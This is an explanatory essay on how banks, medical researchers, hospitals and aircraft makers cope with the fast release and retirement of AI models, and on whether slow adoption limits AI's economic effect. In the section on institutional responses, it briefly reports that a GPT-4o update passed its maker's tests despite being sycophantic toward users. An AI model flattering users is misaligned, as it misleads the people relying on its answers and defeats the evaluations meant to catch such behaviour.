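Under the OCC's framework, a bank may assess each use of a model before launch and again after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The bank may also adapt the extent and frequency of its checks to how fast the model changes, including when a supplier updates it continuously. The framework creates no new requirements and sets no number of days. State regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own AI examination guide (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for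 inspecting AI*, 2026).

A bank's delay therefore depends largely on which changes it chooses to treat as material. Suppose a bank uses one lab's flagship in 50 different ways and treats every new release as material. At one release every 60 days, it would have to make about 300 assessments a year. If only ten of those uses could seriously harm a customer, and the bank fully assessed only those, it would have to make about 60 full assessments a year.

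The OCC encourages banks to base this distinction on consequences rather than technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank could upgrade the drafting model on the day a new version is released and still spend months reviewing the payment program.

### Medical research

Publishing a study of a chatbot can take as long as an FDA review, even without a regulator's approval, because researchers have to recruit participants, analyse results and get through peer review. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases in December 2023 and let half the doctors use GPT-4. The results appeared on October 28, 2024, when GPT-4 was 594 days old and OpenAI had already released GPT-4o and its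 first reasoning models.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested GPT-4o and two other models with almost 1,300 members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, when GPT-4o was about 21 months old. The researchers had posted a preprint the previous April, when the model was 11 months old. Both trials took about ten times as long to reach a journal as the gap between model releases, though they are two prominent examples and not a survey of the field.

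In both studies, the more important findings were about people using AI, and these are less likely to become outdated than the scores for AI alone. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but doctors who used it did hardly better than those who didn't. In the Oxford study, the models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 35%. A newer model would make the scores for AI alone obsolete, but it wouldn't necessarily help people describe their symptoms fully or make doctors accept a correct suggestion.

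Retiring a model also prevents scientists from repeating an experiment when they doubt its result. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement makes models unavailable for continuing and comparative studies. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing their analysis in advance so that they can rerun it on the current model before publication. They can do this quickly for a set of exam questions, but not for a trial that needs another 50 doctors.

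### How institutions can cope

The most obvious response is to freeze one version, as is normal for aircraft and most medical devices. The test results then still apply, because the version in use is the one that passed. But an institution that rents its model can freeze it only for as long as the provider agrees. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but giving a model extra training doesn't protect the customer, since OpenAI retires a customised model together with the model it was built on.

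Approving a plan for future changes, as the FDA does, keeps a product closer to the current state of the art. This approach relies on the tests in the plan rather than on the regulator's review of each change, so it works only if those tests are good. For Fibresolve, two accuracy targets and a comparison of subgroups cover much of what could go wrong. A general medical chatbot is harder to test, because it could answer a thousand prepared questions correctly and still give dangerous advice on a subject nobody had thought to include. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, passed the company's tests despite being sycophantic.

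An institution can also host an open-weight model on its own computers. Nobody can then withdraw the model, and every answer in a study can come from exactly the same weights. Open-weight models lag in capability, but closed models also fall behind during validation. If the best open-weight model starts six months behind the closed ones, it will be 18 months behind after a year of validation, compared with 12 for a closed model. A hospital that can accept a 12-month lag can probably accept 18 months for many jobs, and in return it gets years of use instead of 24 days. The hospital also has to buy or rent the hardware and take over security from the lab.

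A company that rents a hosted copy of an open-weight model can still lose access when the host retires it. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives customers 14 days' notice before it retires a model, less than a quarter of Anthropic's minimum. The customer can move the same weights to another host, which is impossible with Claude, but may have to do so quickly.

The last option is to keep AI out of the step that needs approval. In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires a software tool to be qualified if it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, but not if engineers verify the output by the normal process. An aircraft maker can therefore use a newly released model to draft code, provided that the code goes through the same reviews and tests as code written by a person.

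Of the four responses, only this one lets an institution use every release. But the checks remain as slow as before, which limits how much time the institution saves. People may also check less carefully once the model is usually right, and then the checks provide little protection.

### Whether adoption sets the economic pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that delays like these matter more to the economy than the speed of invention. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing their habits to use them. Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity rose decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around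 many small motors.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. On this view, the slow approval of medical AI is partly a reasonable response to such failures, and releasing a better model every 60 days would not remove the need to test it in hospitals.

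Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that generative AI has spread unusually fast. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults used it, but they note that this use made up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, the economists who ran the survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, put the share at 5.7%, which is still small but well above the earlier range.

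Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people do not wait for their institutions. Many doctors already consult ordinary chatbots about patients, whether or not their hospital has approved one. This is a good objection to measuring adoption by official approval times, but it is weaker evidence of economic change, because a doctor who checks a diagnosis on a phone still sees about the same number of patients. Some of the delay also protects nobody, because doctors are already using chatbots that their hospital has not validated.

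A second objection is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an AI agent can rewrite the old software that connects to it, prepare documents for a regulator and train staff. This would shorten the manufacturer's part of an FDA review more easily than the agency's. It would do little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for six months to see whether they recover.

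The data for early 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

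Adoption figures depend on definitions as much as release counts do. The US Census Bureau's survey, which includes many very small firms and asks about the previous two weeks, found that only around 18% of businesses were using AI at about the same time. The executives' answers are estimates by people who may not see what their staff do with AI, and they came before most of the flagship models of 2026. The leading AI companies' revenue was growing rapidly at the time, so some customers were finding the new models worth paying for.

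Release frequency in itself matters little to an institution that approves models slowly. Suppose a hospital starts a 12-month validation on a random date and picks the newest model. If a lab releases a model every 60 days, the hospital's choice will be 30 days old on average at the start and 395 at the end. If the lab releases one every 30 days, the approved model will be 380 days old on average, which is 15 days newer. Halving the validation time instead would make it 182 days newer, about twelve times the benefit. The hospital benefits from how much the labs' models improve each year, however many releases that takes.

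The same calculation gives a different result for a software company that adopts a new model within a week, as some of Vercel's customers seem to. Faster releases would cut the average age of its model from 37 days to 22, a real but modest benefit. AI labs are quicker still, because they can use a model in their own research before they release it to the public. If AI's largest effect comes through faster AI research, as Alexander and his colleagues expect, slow approval in hospitals and banks would not delay it much. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that hospitals and banks still have to approve the resulting models before most people are any better off.
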